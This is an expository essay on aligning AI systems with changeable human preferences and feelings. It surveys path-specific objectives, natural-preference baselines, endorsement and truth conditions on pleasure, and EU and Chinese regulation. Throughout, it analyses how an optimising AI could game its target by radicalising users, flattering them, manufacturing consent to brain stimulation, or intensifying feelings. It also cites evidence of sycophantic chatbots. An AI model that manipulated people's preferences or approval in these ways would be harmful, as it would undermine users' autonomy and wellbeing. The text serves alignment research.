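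But a short horizon favours clickbait, and a designer who lengthens it to remove clickbait may make it worthwhile for the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, even a one-step horizon won't help him, because he rewards each new theory at once. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adds that it's often hard to tell how far ahead a trained system actually plans.

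### Removing the reason to influence people

A different approach lets an AI plan far ahead but gives it nothing to gain from a change in the person. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose that designers mark certain parts of the world as *delicate*. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy for deliberate action to harm it, and people's political beliefs are an example. Let $Z$ be the delicate part, $a$ an action, and $\bar a$ a default action such as doing nothing. Instead of the full result of $a$, the AI maximises

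$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})$$

which is the result $a$ would have if the delicate part had developed as it would under $\bar a$.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. If designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it earns nothing and the agent goes the long way round. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent does take the short way. It adapts to what has happened without having a reason to bring it about. (Whether it should then stop for ice cream is another matter.)

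Farquhar and colleagues also tried this on a simulated recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topic it shows them. Removing the incentive slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even a random recommender moved preferences a little, and an accurate one moves them more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like.

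An AI with no reason to influence people may still do so as a side effect. For safety, the delicate part must also be *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. The researchers say this is hard to prove. In their example of instability, the articles that most interest someone, given their present views, also happen to radicalise them, and a recommender would show them those articles just because they are interesting.

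The score is also hard to compute. It depends on how Bob would react if the AI's action had its full effect on everything else, but his preferences had developed as if the AI hadn't acted. Nobody can observe that combination over more than one step, and the researchers note that experiments alone can't in general identify the effect. A designer needs a simulation or further assumptions, and so must again rely on a model of Bob.

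### Scoring by natural preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* puts the approaches of Farquhar and Carroll into one general form. The AI judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if it had done nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

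This helps Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. He would recover after one step if left alone, so his conspiracy-minded self judges only the first step and his natural self judges the rest. Over ten steps, showing him theories throughout scores $100-900=-800$, and stopping at once scores $-100+90=-10$. The best policy shows him one last theory and then stops, which scores $100+90=190$. Under initial evaluation, the best policy would have kept him a conspiracy theorist for good.

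Using natural preferences doesn't help Derek, the would-be poet. If the AI does nothing, he keeps his ambition and never acts on it, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones. The AI still urges him into a life he will hate, and his hatred of it doesn't count because he wouldn't have felt it without the AI's influence. Clickbait also scores well, because users wouldn't become disillusioned with it if they never saw it.

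A stricter rule lets the AI maximise real-time reward only through policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it. This protects Derek and Bob, but in most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is doing nothing. Most real help would also break the rule. If an AI helps the novelist Clara finish her book, she will probably want things she wouldn't otherwise have wanted, such as a publisher or a long rest. The rule might even give the AI a reason to manipulate her, because it could help with the novel and then talk her out of any new wishes to return her preferences to their natural course.

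### Asking every version of the person

The paper's own proposal allows influence, so long as nobody the person could become would object. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach would rate it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged from state $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some versions of the person without being worse for others. The paper calls this ParetoUD, after the economist's idea of Pareto efficiency.

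Under this rule, an AI tutor could teach someone to enjoy algebra if both the bored pupil and the later enthusiast would rate the lessons above no lessons. But replacing inaction with influence for one step would lose natural Bob 110 points, and the reverse swap would lose conspiracy-minded Bob 200, so inaction is the only policy that satisfies both. Inaction is also the only option for Diana's AI trainer, because she hates being nudged to exercise when she is tired.

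Doing nothing always passes the test, and it is often the only option that does. The paper accepts this, and suggests that if a system has no unambiguously good action to take, designers should ask whether to build it at all.

Another difficulty is that $\Theta$ includes every state the AI could put the person in, whether or not it ever would. If the AI is persuasive enough to make Ann detest apples, it must also satisfy the version of Ann who detests them, so it may no longer be allowed to give the actual Ann the apple she wants. A more capable AI could produce more versions of a person, each of which can rule out actions.

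### When natural change is bad

People's preferences can also go wrong without any AI. If Bob's friends would have drawn him into conspiracy theories anyway, the AI should supply those theories if it is judged by his natural preferences. The chatbots in *Just the Facts* weakened beliefs that would otherwise have persisted. Any measure of distance from natural change would count this as influence, just as it would if the chatbots had strengthened those beliefs.

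Teaching and therapy are meant to change people, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* acknowledges that this influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or therapist. It also acknowledges that a target based on natural change forgoes any improvement beyond what that change would bring. A designer could exempt tutors and therapists, but many manipulative systems could also be described as teaching people something.

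*Constructive Alignment* questions whether there is a neutral course to depart from. Psychologists have found that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand, so even a random recommender shapes the preferences of people who choose from its lists. Asking people what they want can also shape their answers. More people favour a medical treatment when researchers give its survival rate than when they give the equivalent death rate. The paper also points out that societies shape some preferences on purpose. Public health programmes try to make people want to stop smoking, and few people object on the grounds that smokers would naturally have continued.

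The baseline can move as well. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which language models learn from people's preferences while their output changes those preferences. It argues that personalising the models only gives each user a smaller echo chamber. If everybody Bob knows talks to chatbots, then what he would want without his own chatbot already reflects the influence of theirs. Each system could stay close to its baseline while all of them together moved that baseline a long way. Similarly, if a company re-measured the baseline every year and allowed a shift of 3 points each time, preferences could move 30 points in ten years without breaking the limit. Measuring from before people first used the system would prevent this, but after ten years nobody would have a reliable estimate of what those people would want without it.

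### Judging how a change came about

One way to avoid relying on the baseline is to look at how preferences change instead of how far they move. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can really change, and that some changes are legitimate and others aren't. An AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out the cooking robot that stops someone from picking up an onion because they might come to like onions.

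Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. A measure of how far their preferences moved might give both the same score. Ammann distinguishes them by how far each directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In a third case, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz through a recommender's videos. Finley could have stopped watching, but didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the recommender may exploit compulsive habits. Ammann thinks this case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

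This test fits ordinary judgements better than one based on distance. It allows good teaching, since a tutor who answers a pupil's objections and accepts her decision to stop would pass, however much the pupil changes. An auditor could also apply part of the test by reading the record of a conversation, without guessing what Bob would have wanted if his life had gone differently.

It has exceptions in both directions, though. Someone who checks into a clinic they can't leave for a month has given up the power to stop, perhaps wisely. And an AI could leave Clara free to stop while making sure that she never wants to. Her freedom would then mean as little as the approval of an addict whose regret the AI has removed. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point, and more work might deal with such cases. For now, people can use it to judge a change, but nobody has turned it into a score,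 and an AI could look for ways to game such a score too.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches. It calls for limits on manipulation, and for changes in people's values to be coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, and to leave people with more power over their own lives. These added criteria would allow the algebra lessons that a limit on distance forbids. But a designer would have to decide what counts as well informed or coherent, which the baseline was meant to make unnecessary.

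### A natural mood

The same methods might seem to carry over to a hedonic target. Cognitive states in the step-by-step model already include emotions, so a person's natural mood is simply how they would feel if the AI did nothing. Suppose a designer penalises departures from it. If $H$ is Ann's pleasure and $H_0$ is what it would naturally have been, the score is

$$H-\lambda\,|H-H_0|$$

When $\lambda$ is below 1, each unit of pleasure above the natural level still adds $1-\lambda$ to the score, so the AI has the same reason as before to use electrodes. When $\lambda$ is above 1, each extra unit lowers the score, so the AI does best by leaving Ann exactly as happy as she would have been otherwise. If it cheered her up by accident, it would gain by making her miserable again. No value of $\lambda$ makes the AI prefer a visit from her friend to an electrode that gives her the same pleasure.

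A penalty on changing people's preferences can work better than a penalty on changing their feelings, because an AI can satisfy preferences by changing only the world. An AI with a hedonic target has to change how people feel, so forbidding every departure from their natural mood would rule out even telling a joke.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues carries over better, if the designer treats Ann's capacity to feel as delicate instead of the feeling itself. Her feelings come from an event $e$ through perception, appraisal and the production of feeling, so the AI could score

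$$f_0=F_0(A_0(P_0(e)))$$

where the zeros mark how Ann would have perceived, appraised and felt things if the AI had never acted on her. A visit from her friend then earns credit, because it would have pleased the unaltered Ann. Electrodes and euphoric drugs earn nothing, because they change only $F$. However, a forged message from the friend earns full credit, since the unaltered Ann would have believed it. So would an endless supply of funny clips. To rule out the forgery, the designer would have to require that the good news be true, and the target would no longer depend only on feelings.

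It would also give no credit for some valuable medical treatments. Suppose Ann needs an operation. An anaesthetic works by changing what she feels, so the score would count the pain she would have felt without it, even if she had it. The AI would therefore have no reason to give it to her. Painkillers, antidepressants and therapy that helped her take setbacks less hard would get no credit either. The designer could make an exception for treatments that Ann asks for, but an AI that wanted to use the drug or the electrode would then have a reason to get her to ask for it.

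## Counting only feelings that the person endorses

An exception for treatments that Ann asks for lets her approval decide which of her good feelings count. The main family of safeguards for a hedonic target applies a similar idea to every pleasure. The AI gets credit for a feeling only if the feeling meets a further condition, so the score changes from $H=\int f(t)\,dt$ to

$$H_c=\int c(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

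where $c(t)$ is 1 if the feeling at time $t$ meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't.

An *endorsement condition* counts a feeling only if the person approves of having it in the way they do. Other conditions require the pleasure to be about something true or deserving, or to arise in a permitted way, such as in response to a real event. Philosophers developed most of these ideas to answer objections like Nozick's experience machine, not to restrain an optimiser.

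Three cases help test them. An AI stimulates Ann's brain so that she feels wonderful whatever happens to her. A chatbot tells Clara every day that the chapters of her novel are brilliant, though they are dull. Ruth has had severe depression for a year when a treatment works and her mood lifts. Most designers would want to give the AI full credit for Ruth's treatment and none for the stimulation or the flattery.

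### Informed and autonomous happiness

The philosopher Wayne Sumner argued in 1996 that welfare is authentic happiness. As Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Sumner thinks happiness consists of a judgement that your life measures up to your standards and a feeling of fulfilment. He counts happiness as authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

*What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen, 2008) illustrates the information requirement with a businessman who reaches the end of his life believing that his family loves him and his community respects him. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, and his partner was embezzling from the firm. According to Sumner, a person is well enough informed when no further information would change how she rates her life. If the businessman learned the truth,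 he might call his life a farce or say that it was great anyway, and Sumner leaves that decision to him.

The autonomy requirement addresses cases in which people have learned to expect too little. A hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife may report being satisfied because indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. Sumner favours a test similar to the philosopher John Christman's, which depends on whether a person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had paid attention to how she was acquiring it.

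On this account, Ann's pleasure counts only if she would approve of the stimulation if she knew all about it. Clara's doesn't count if learning the truth about her chapters would make her rate her life lower, but it does if she wouldn't mind because she writes for fun. Ruth can find out exactly how her treatment works and still be glad of it, so her happiness counts once she has recovered. These verdicts are sensible, and they depend on what each woman cares about rather than on a designer's list of good things.

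The condition causes problems when it is applied to suffering. In an example of Petersen's, a stranger points a toy gun that you think is real at your head, counts to ten and walks away. Since you were terrified only because you were misinformed, Petersen argues, Sumner's theory implies that we can't say you had negative welfare at that moment. An AI built on this rule could frighten people with fake threats whenever that was useful, without lowering its score. The designer should therefore apply the condition only to pleasure and count all suffering in full. This also deals with Ann's anaesthetic, because the AI gets credit for the pain it prevents.

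Petersen also doubts that misinformed happiness should count for nothing. Suppose you could make a dying man very happy by visiting him, but only because he wrongly thinks you like him. If welfare is all that matters and Sumner is right about welfare, his happiness gives you no reason to go. A designer could instead give such pleasure reduced credit, an option Sumner mentions, but an optimiser could offset the reduction by making the pleasure more intense. At one tenth of full credit, a deceptive pleasure of 100 still scores 10, more than an honest pleasure of 6. The reduction is safe only if the scale has a maximum. If no pleasure can exceed 10 before the reduction, for example, a deceptive one can score at most 1.

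### Pleasure in what is true or deserving

Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude towards some state of affairs, so he can adjust its value according to what the person is pleased about. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, gives a rule for adjusting by truth. If $I$ is the intensity of a pleasure, its contribution to welfare is

$$W=\begin{cases} I & \text{if its object is real}\\ n\,I & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

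where $n$ is well below 1. For example, a tennis fan is thrilled to shake Roger Federer's hand, but it turns out that he met a lookalike, so his pleasure earns the lower rate. Someone who enjoys a "cheesecake" cleverly made of chicken is in a different position if what he enjoys is the taste. He really is having that taste, so his pleasure counts in full.

By the same reasoning, the rule counts Ann's pleasure from the electrode, because she is pleased to be having a certain sensation and she is having it. The rule discounts Clara's pleasure in having written brilliant chapters, but if the chatbot can get her to enjoy the compliments for their own sake, it gets full credit, because the compliments are real. Ruth's pleasure in seeing her children again counts too. But her mood may have lifted before she was pleased about anything in particular, and the rule has no obvious way to score a mood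 that isn't about anything.

Weighting pleasure by whether its object deserves it can do more to discount the pleasure from Ann's electrode. Berkovski finds an early version in Aristotle, which multiplies a pleasure by more than 1 if the activity is good, by something between 0 and 1 if it is neutral, and by a negative number if it is bad, so a torturer's enjoyment makes his own life worse. Ann's sensation would presumably get a low multiplier, if the designer can find a standard of worth for setting it. But an AI would look for the deserving object that it could most easily make people ecstatic about. It might leave Ann's electrode in place and get her to feel the same bliss about the existence of Mozart.

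Feldman doesn't recommend either adjustment for judging how well a life goes. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he offers them to people who object to hedonism, and he suspects they are looking at the lives in question from outside or projecting their own tastes onto them. He does adjust for desert when he evaluates whole worlds, but then he asks whether the person deserves the pleasure.

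### Feelings that respond to events

A causal-route condition gives credit only for feelings that come about in the right way. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason to care about the route. Emotions help people find out about their situation by directing their attention and making some things seem to matter more than others. Suppose Clara's editor stops replying. She would normally feel uneasy enough to ask why, but if a chatbot keeps her cheerful all day, she may never ask.

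Ifländer and colleagues use the term *affective self-alienation* for a gradual process in which a person's emotional responses come to reflect a system's influence instead of her own history of valuing things. They think this harms her even if the new responses feel natural and she doesn't recognise the harm. She can't easily notice what she has stopped caring about, because the feelings that would have alerted her have also changed.

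They rely mostly on argument, and the evidence they cite concerns more visible harm than self-alienation. For instance, in one analysis of over 391,000 messages, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. All the users had suffered negative outcomes, so we can't infer from this figure how common sycophancy or self-alienation is among users in general.

A hedonist can accept much of this argument. Feelings that misinform Clara may reduce her pleasure later, and a long-run hedonic score would count that. But her pleasure won't fall if the AI also answers her letters, finds her another editor and deals with everything else that unease would have warned her about. Someone who still thinks Clara has lost something must value her being in touch with her situation for its own sake.

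A designer could turn the idea into a test by asking whether a feeling would have been different if events had been different. Ann's pleasure fails because she would feel wonderful even at a funeral. Clara's pleasure fails too, even if her chapters happen to be good, because the chatbot would praise them however badly she wrote. This is an advantage over the truth condition, under which an indiscriminate flatterer gets full credit whenever the flattery is accurate.

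The test also explains why Ruth's treatment seems different from Ann's electrode. While Ruth was ill, she felt terrible whether the news was good or bad. If the treatment works by letting good news cheer her up again, her feelings have become more responsive to events, and it doesn't matter whether a conversation, a drug or an electrode did it. A treatment that left her equally cheerful about everything would fail the test.

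This condition handles the three cases best, but an AI can still game it by intensifying a person's feelings. Opioid injections made Berridge's rats enjoy sugar more, and an AI that did something similar to Ann might leave her overjoyed whenever she found a matching pair of socks. Her joy would respond to a real event and vanish if the socks didn't match. To rule this out, the designer would have to say how much joy a matching pair of socks warrants, which brings back Feldman's problem of finding a standard.

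| Condition | Ann's electrode | Clara's flatterer | Ruth's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves, informed and autonomous | Counts only if she would approve knowing everything | Fails if the truth would lower her view of her life | Counts after recovery, but perhaps not before |
| Her pleasure is about something real | Counts, because the sensation is real | Fails, unless she enjoys the praise itself | Counts, but unclear for a general mood |
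| Her feelings respond to events | Fails | Fails | Counts if it restores her responses |

### When a depressed person can't approve

Before her treatment, Ruth may say that she doesn't deserve to feel better, or that happiness from a pill wouldn't be hers. If the AI gets credit only for feelings she approves of, it has no reason to offer her a treatment that could make her happy when she needs it most.

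Giving her more information may not help. Hawkins discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's *The Color Purple*, whose violent husband has told her for years that she is stupid and ugly. If someone showed Celie that she is talented and that people could love her, she might recognise that other lives are happier but still not think them better *for her*, because she feels unworthy of them. Low self-worth is partly a feeling, and correcting false beliefs doesn't always change it. Successful people can spend years in therapy without getting rid of it.

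A designer could ask what Ruth would approve of if she weren't depressed. Hawkins replies that low self-worth is also common in people with no psychiatric illness. Some people are born more sensitive to rejection and may come to think badly of themselves even though nobody has indoctrinated or abused them. Their attitude seems authentic. The designer could also require a reasonable level of self-esteem, but Hawkins doubts that people could agree on the level without first agreeing on which choices are bad.

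She describes the underlying problem as one in which a person has no reason now to choose a life that she would value once she was living it. Ruth's recovery fits this description, but so does Clara's life on the enjoyable drug, which Clara would also come to approve of. A rule that lets the AI rely on Ruth's later approval therefore lets it rely on Clara's too.

Counting suffering in full removes part of the difficulty, because the AI then gets credit for relieving Ruth's misery whether or not she approves, and needs her approval only for happiness beyond that. Sumner makes a similar exception for animals and small children, who can't meet his requirements, and counts their pleasure and pain as they are. But counting all suffering would also reward an AI for numbing everybody's grief, and an AI could bypass people's objections by classifying those people as too ill to object.

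It seems better to keep the decision about treatment out of the score. Many depressed people who can't imagine deserving happiness will still agree to see a doctor. Agreeing to try a treatment requires much less than endorsing its result. If a person can't make even that decision, someone who gains nothing from the score should judge whether the person can consent.

### Manufacturing the approval

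The central objection to the endorsement condition is that endorsement is an attitude, and an AI can change attitudes. An AI scored on endorsed pleasure can raise its score by producing both the pleasure and the endorsement.

Suppose stimulation gives Ann 10 units of pleasure a day, but she disapproves of it, so it scores 0. The best ordinary life the AI can arrange for her scores 6 a day. If the AI instead spends thirty days getting her to approve of the stimulation, scoring nothing in that time, and then starts it, the total after $D$ days is $10(D-30)$, compared with $6D$ for the ordinary life. The two totals are equal on day 75, and the stimulation total is higher after that. If the stimulation gave her 100 units a day, its total would overtake the other on day 32. So the stronger the pleasure, the more the AI gains by getting her to approve of it. This strategy resembles changing higher-order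 preferences first, except that the AI now has to supply the pleasure as well.

Sumner's autonomy requirement is supposed to exclude approval of this kind. Under Christman's test, Ann's approval wouldn't be autonomous if she would have resisted had she noticed how her view of electrodes was changing. Hawkins shows how the test can fail. She imagines a girl whose loving parents send her to a school that teaches female subservience, forbid her to talk to neighbours with other views, and let her see that the school punishes independent girls severely. She trusts her parents and doesn't yet believe that one-sided teaching is suspicious, so she wouldn't resist even if she watched the whole process carefully. Only someone who already valued open inquiry would object.

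A useful AI assistant also earns people's trust. If Ann has relied on one for years and it has usually been right, she may see exactly how it is changing her mind about electrodes and be happy to let it.

Christman's test may still catch some of these influences. Hawkins describes a scene in the film *Water* in which a Hindu widow learns that the rules confining her to a life of poverty may exist only to save families the cost of feeding widows. The discovery changes how she sees her own values. Ann might react in the same way to learning that the AI's score rises when she agrees. But Hawkins sees little prospect of a test that both catches every such influence and has authority for the person being tested. Christman's test has that authority because it relies on the person's own judgement of how she was influenced, but the influence can affect that judgement too.

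### Asking earlier, telling her everything, or letting her go back

A designer could require Ann to approve *before* the AI acts on her. This prevents the AI from gaining by manufacturing her approval, as long as nobody has influenced her already. But it brings back most of the difficulties of fixed preferences, including lock-in. Ann can't approve in advance of a pleasure she has never imagined, and Ruth can't approve at all. Tomasik adds that people predict their own reactions badly. He thinks the brain's response to an experience should usually count for more than what the person expected or remembers. An electrode that Ann agreed to in advance might also disappoint her, although the disappointment would at least lower the hedonic part of the score.

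The designer could instead count approval only if it would survive full information. This is a good defence against the flatterer, who depends on Clara not knowing how dull her chapters are. It helps much less against the electrode, because the AI can be completely honest. Ann may know how she used to feel, how the AI persuaded her and what it gained, and still be glad. Hawkins gives the similar example of a wife who accepts that her husband should eat before she does. Learning how other women live might not change her mind, since her values don't all rest on factual mistakes. Heathwood notes that even a fully informed person's intrinsic desires can change, so full information doesn't guarantee a single stable answer. Asking what the *original* Ann would have approved of with full information would fix the preferences again.

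The remaining reply is to give Ann the right to reverse the change by turning off the current whenever she likes, and to treat her continued use as approval. But continued use may not show approval, since the woman with the thalamic electrode could also turn hers off, and she used it until she had a sore on her finger. A stronger version would turn off the current for some weeks, until any craving had faded, and then ask Ann whether she wants it back. She could then judge from experience, which she couldn't do in advance, and the current wouldn't affect her answer.

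This works best for effects that can be reversed, and changed values are as hard to undo as Clara's altered want. It also gives the wrong answer for Ruth. If her doctors withdrew an effective treatment and waited until it wore off, she might be depressed again when they asked her.

Petersen raises a related difficulty for Sumner's theory. Suppose you were happily deceived in your thirties. In your forties, with full information, you decide that those years were worthless. In your fifties, with the same information but different values, you decide that they were good after all. The theory doesn't specify which judgement is authoritative. If the designer chooses the latest, the AI has a reason to influence Ann's last judgement. Requiring Ann's approval at every stage would remove that reason, but then Ruth's disapproval during one bad month could rule out her treatment.

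### Whether this is still hedonism

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains during their lives were equally well off. Each of the three conditions is incompatible with this view. Two Claras could feel exactly the same every day, even if one had brilliant chapters and an honest reader while the other had dull chapters and a flatterer. A hedonist must say that their lives are equally good for them, which the conditions are meant to rule out.

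There is a case for that position. Berkovski begins with Silvio, who develops cancer but never has a symptom, and dies in a car accident without learning he was ill. The tumours seem to have made no difference to how well his life went. If so, a hedonist can ask why flattery that Clara never discovers should make a difference to how well hers goes.

Feldman answers that his adjusted theories are still hedonist because every good they count is a pleasure. He even suggests treating the object of a pleasure as part of the pleasure. Berkovski compares this with using the word "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it, and we learn nothing new about desks by doing that. If a true pleasure is worth more than an equally strong false one, the extra value can't come from more pleasure, so the theory must contain another source of value. Berkovski concludes that adjusted hedonism amounts to Aristotle's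 rejection of hedonism.

This seems right about the source of the value, but the adjusted theories still resemble hedonism in one respect. They multiply pleasure by another factor, so an AI optimising for them gets no credit for knowledge or achievement that nobody enjoys, which an objective list theory might count.

Berkovski has a different objection to Sumner. Combining happiness with information and autonomy gives appealing results, but he sees no explanation of why they belong together, except that the combination handles the counterexamples. A preference theorist could explain it by saying that people want their happiness to be informed and their own. The target would then depend on what people want, and an AI could game it by shaping their preferences.

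A consistent hedonist could still use the conditions as safeguards without accepting them as an account of welfare. She might think that the electrode would be good for Ann but that no AI should be rewarded for installing it. The complaint that the conditions are arbitrary would then matter less, because a safety rule can work without explaining what makes life worth living. She would have to accept that the AI will pass up some outcomes she considers better.

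### Forbidding instead of scoring

If the conditions are really safety rules, a designer or a legislator can state them as prohibitions. They might forbid an AI to act on anyone's brain without consent. Unlike a discount, an absolute rule can't be outweighed by stronger pleasure. But if the pleasure still counts toward the AI's target once a person consents, the AI has a reason to obtain consent, so someone else should ask for it.

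Lawyers and ethicists have tried to describe the interest that such rules protect. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", although it is addressed mainly to EU institutions and national governments. In 2017 the bioethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a more specific right against technology that directly manipulates a person's neural signals without consent and causes physical or psychological harm. This right doesn't cover flattery by a chatbot, which doesn't act on neural signals directly. It covers a stimulator that Ann never agreed to only if making someone feel wonderful can harm them, and hedonists and their critics disagree about whether it can.

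The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the prohibition to apply, the technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. According to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, all these conditions must be met.

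So the provision does not cover a change in feelings by itself. If the chatbot's flattery makes Clara happy and she goes on living as before, the ban does not apply, because the flattery has not distorted any decision. If it leads her to give up her job and spend her savings on publishing the novel, the ban might apply, provided the technique counts as manipulative or deceptive and the loss is significant. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, include serious effects on psychological health among the relevant harms and mention brain–machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulation, but they also focus on distorted behaviour. Ann's case would depend on whether lying at home in bliss counts as a harmful decision that the current caused her to make.

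The recitals also protect lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment carried out with explicit consent and to medical standards. Ruth's treatment is therefore protected because of who is treating her and under what rules, regardless of the quality of her happiness. None of the scoring conditions uses those criteria.

Ifländer and colleagues point out that the Act mentions emotions explicitly only in connection with systems that recognise them from biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans these systems at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. But Clara may already know that her admirer is a chatbot, and Ifländer and colleagues doubt that this information can undo an attachment.

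China's 2026 interim measures on human-like AI services come closer to regulating feelings. Ifländer and colleagues describe them as the only framework that explicitly prohibits several activities of such services. The measures call for emotional boundaries and for preventing overdependence and the replacement of social contact. A regulator can look for signs of these without proving that a user made a bad decision. But the measures apply only to services that people interact with as if they were human, so they probably would not cover a system that raised someone's mood without talking to them.
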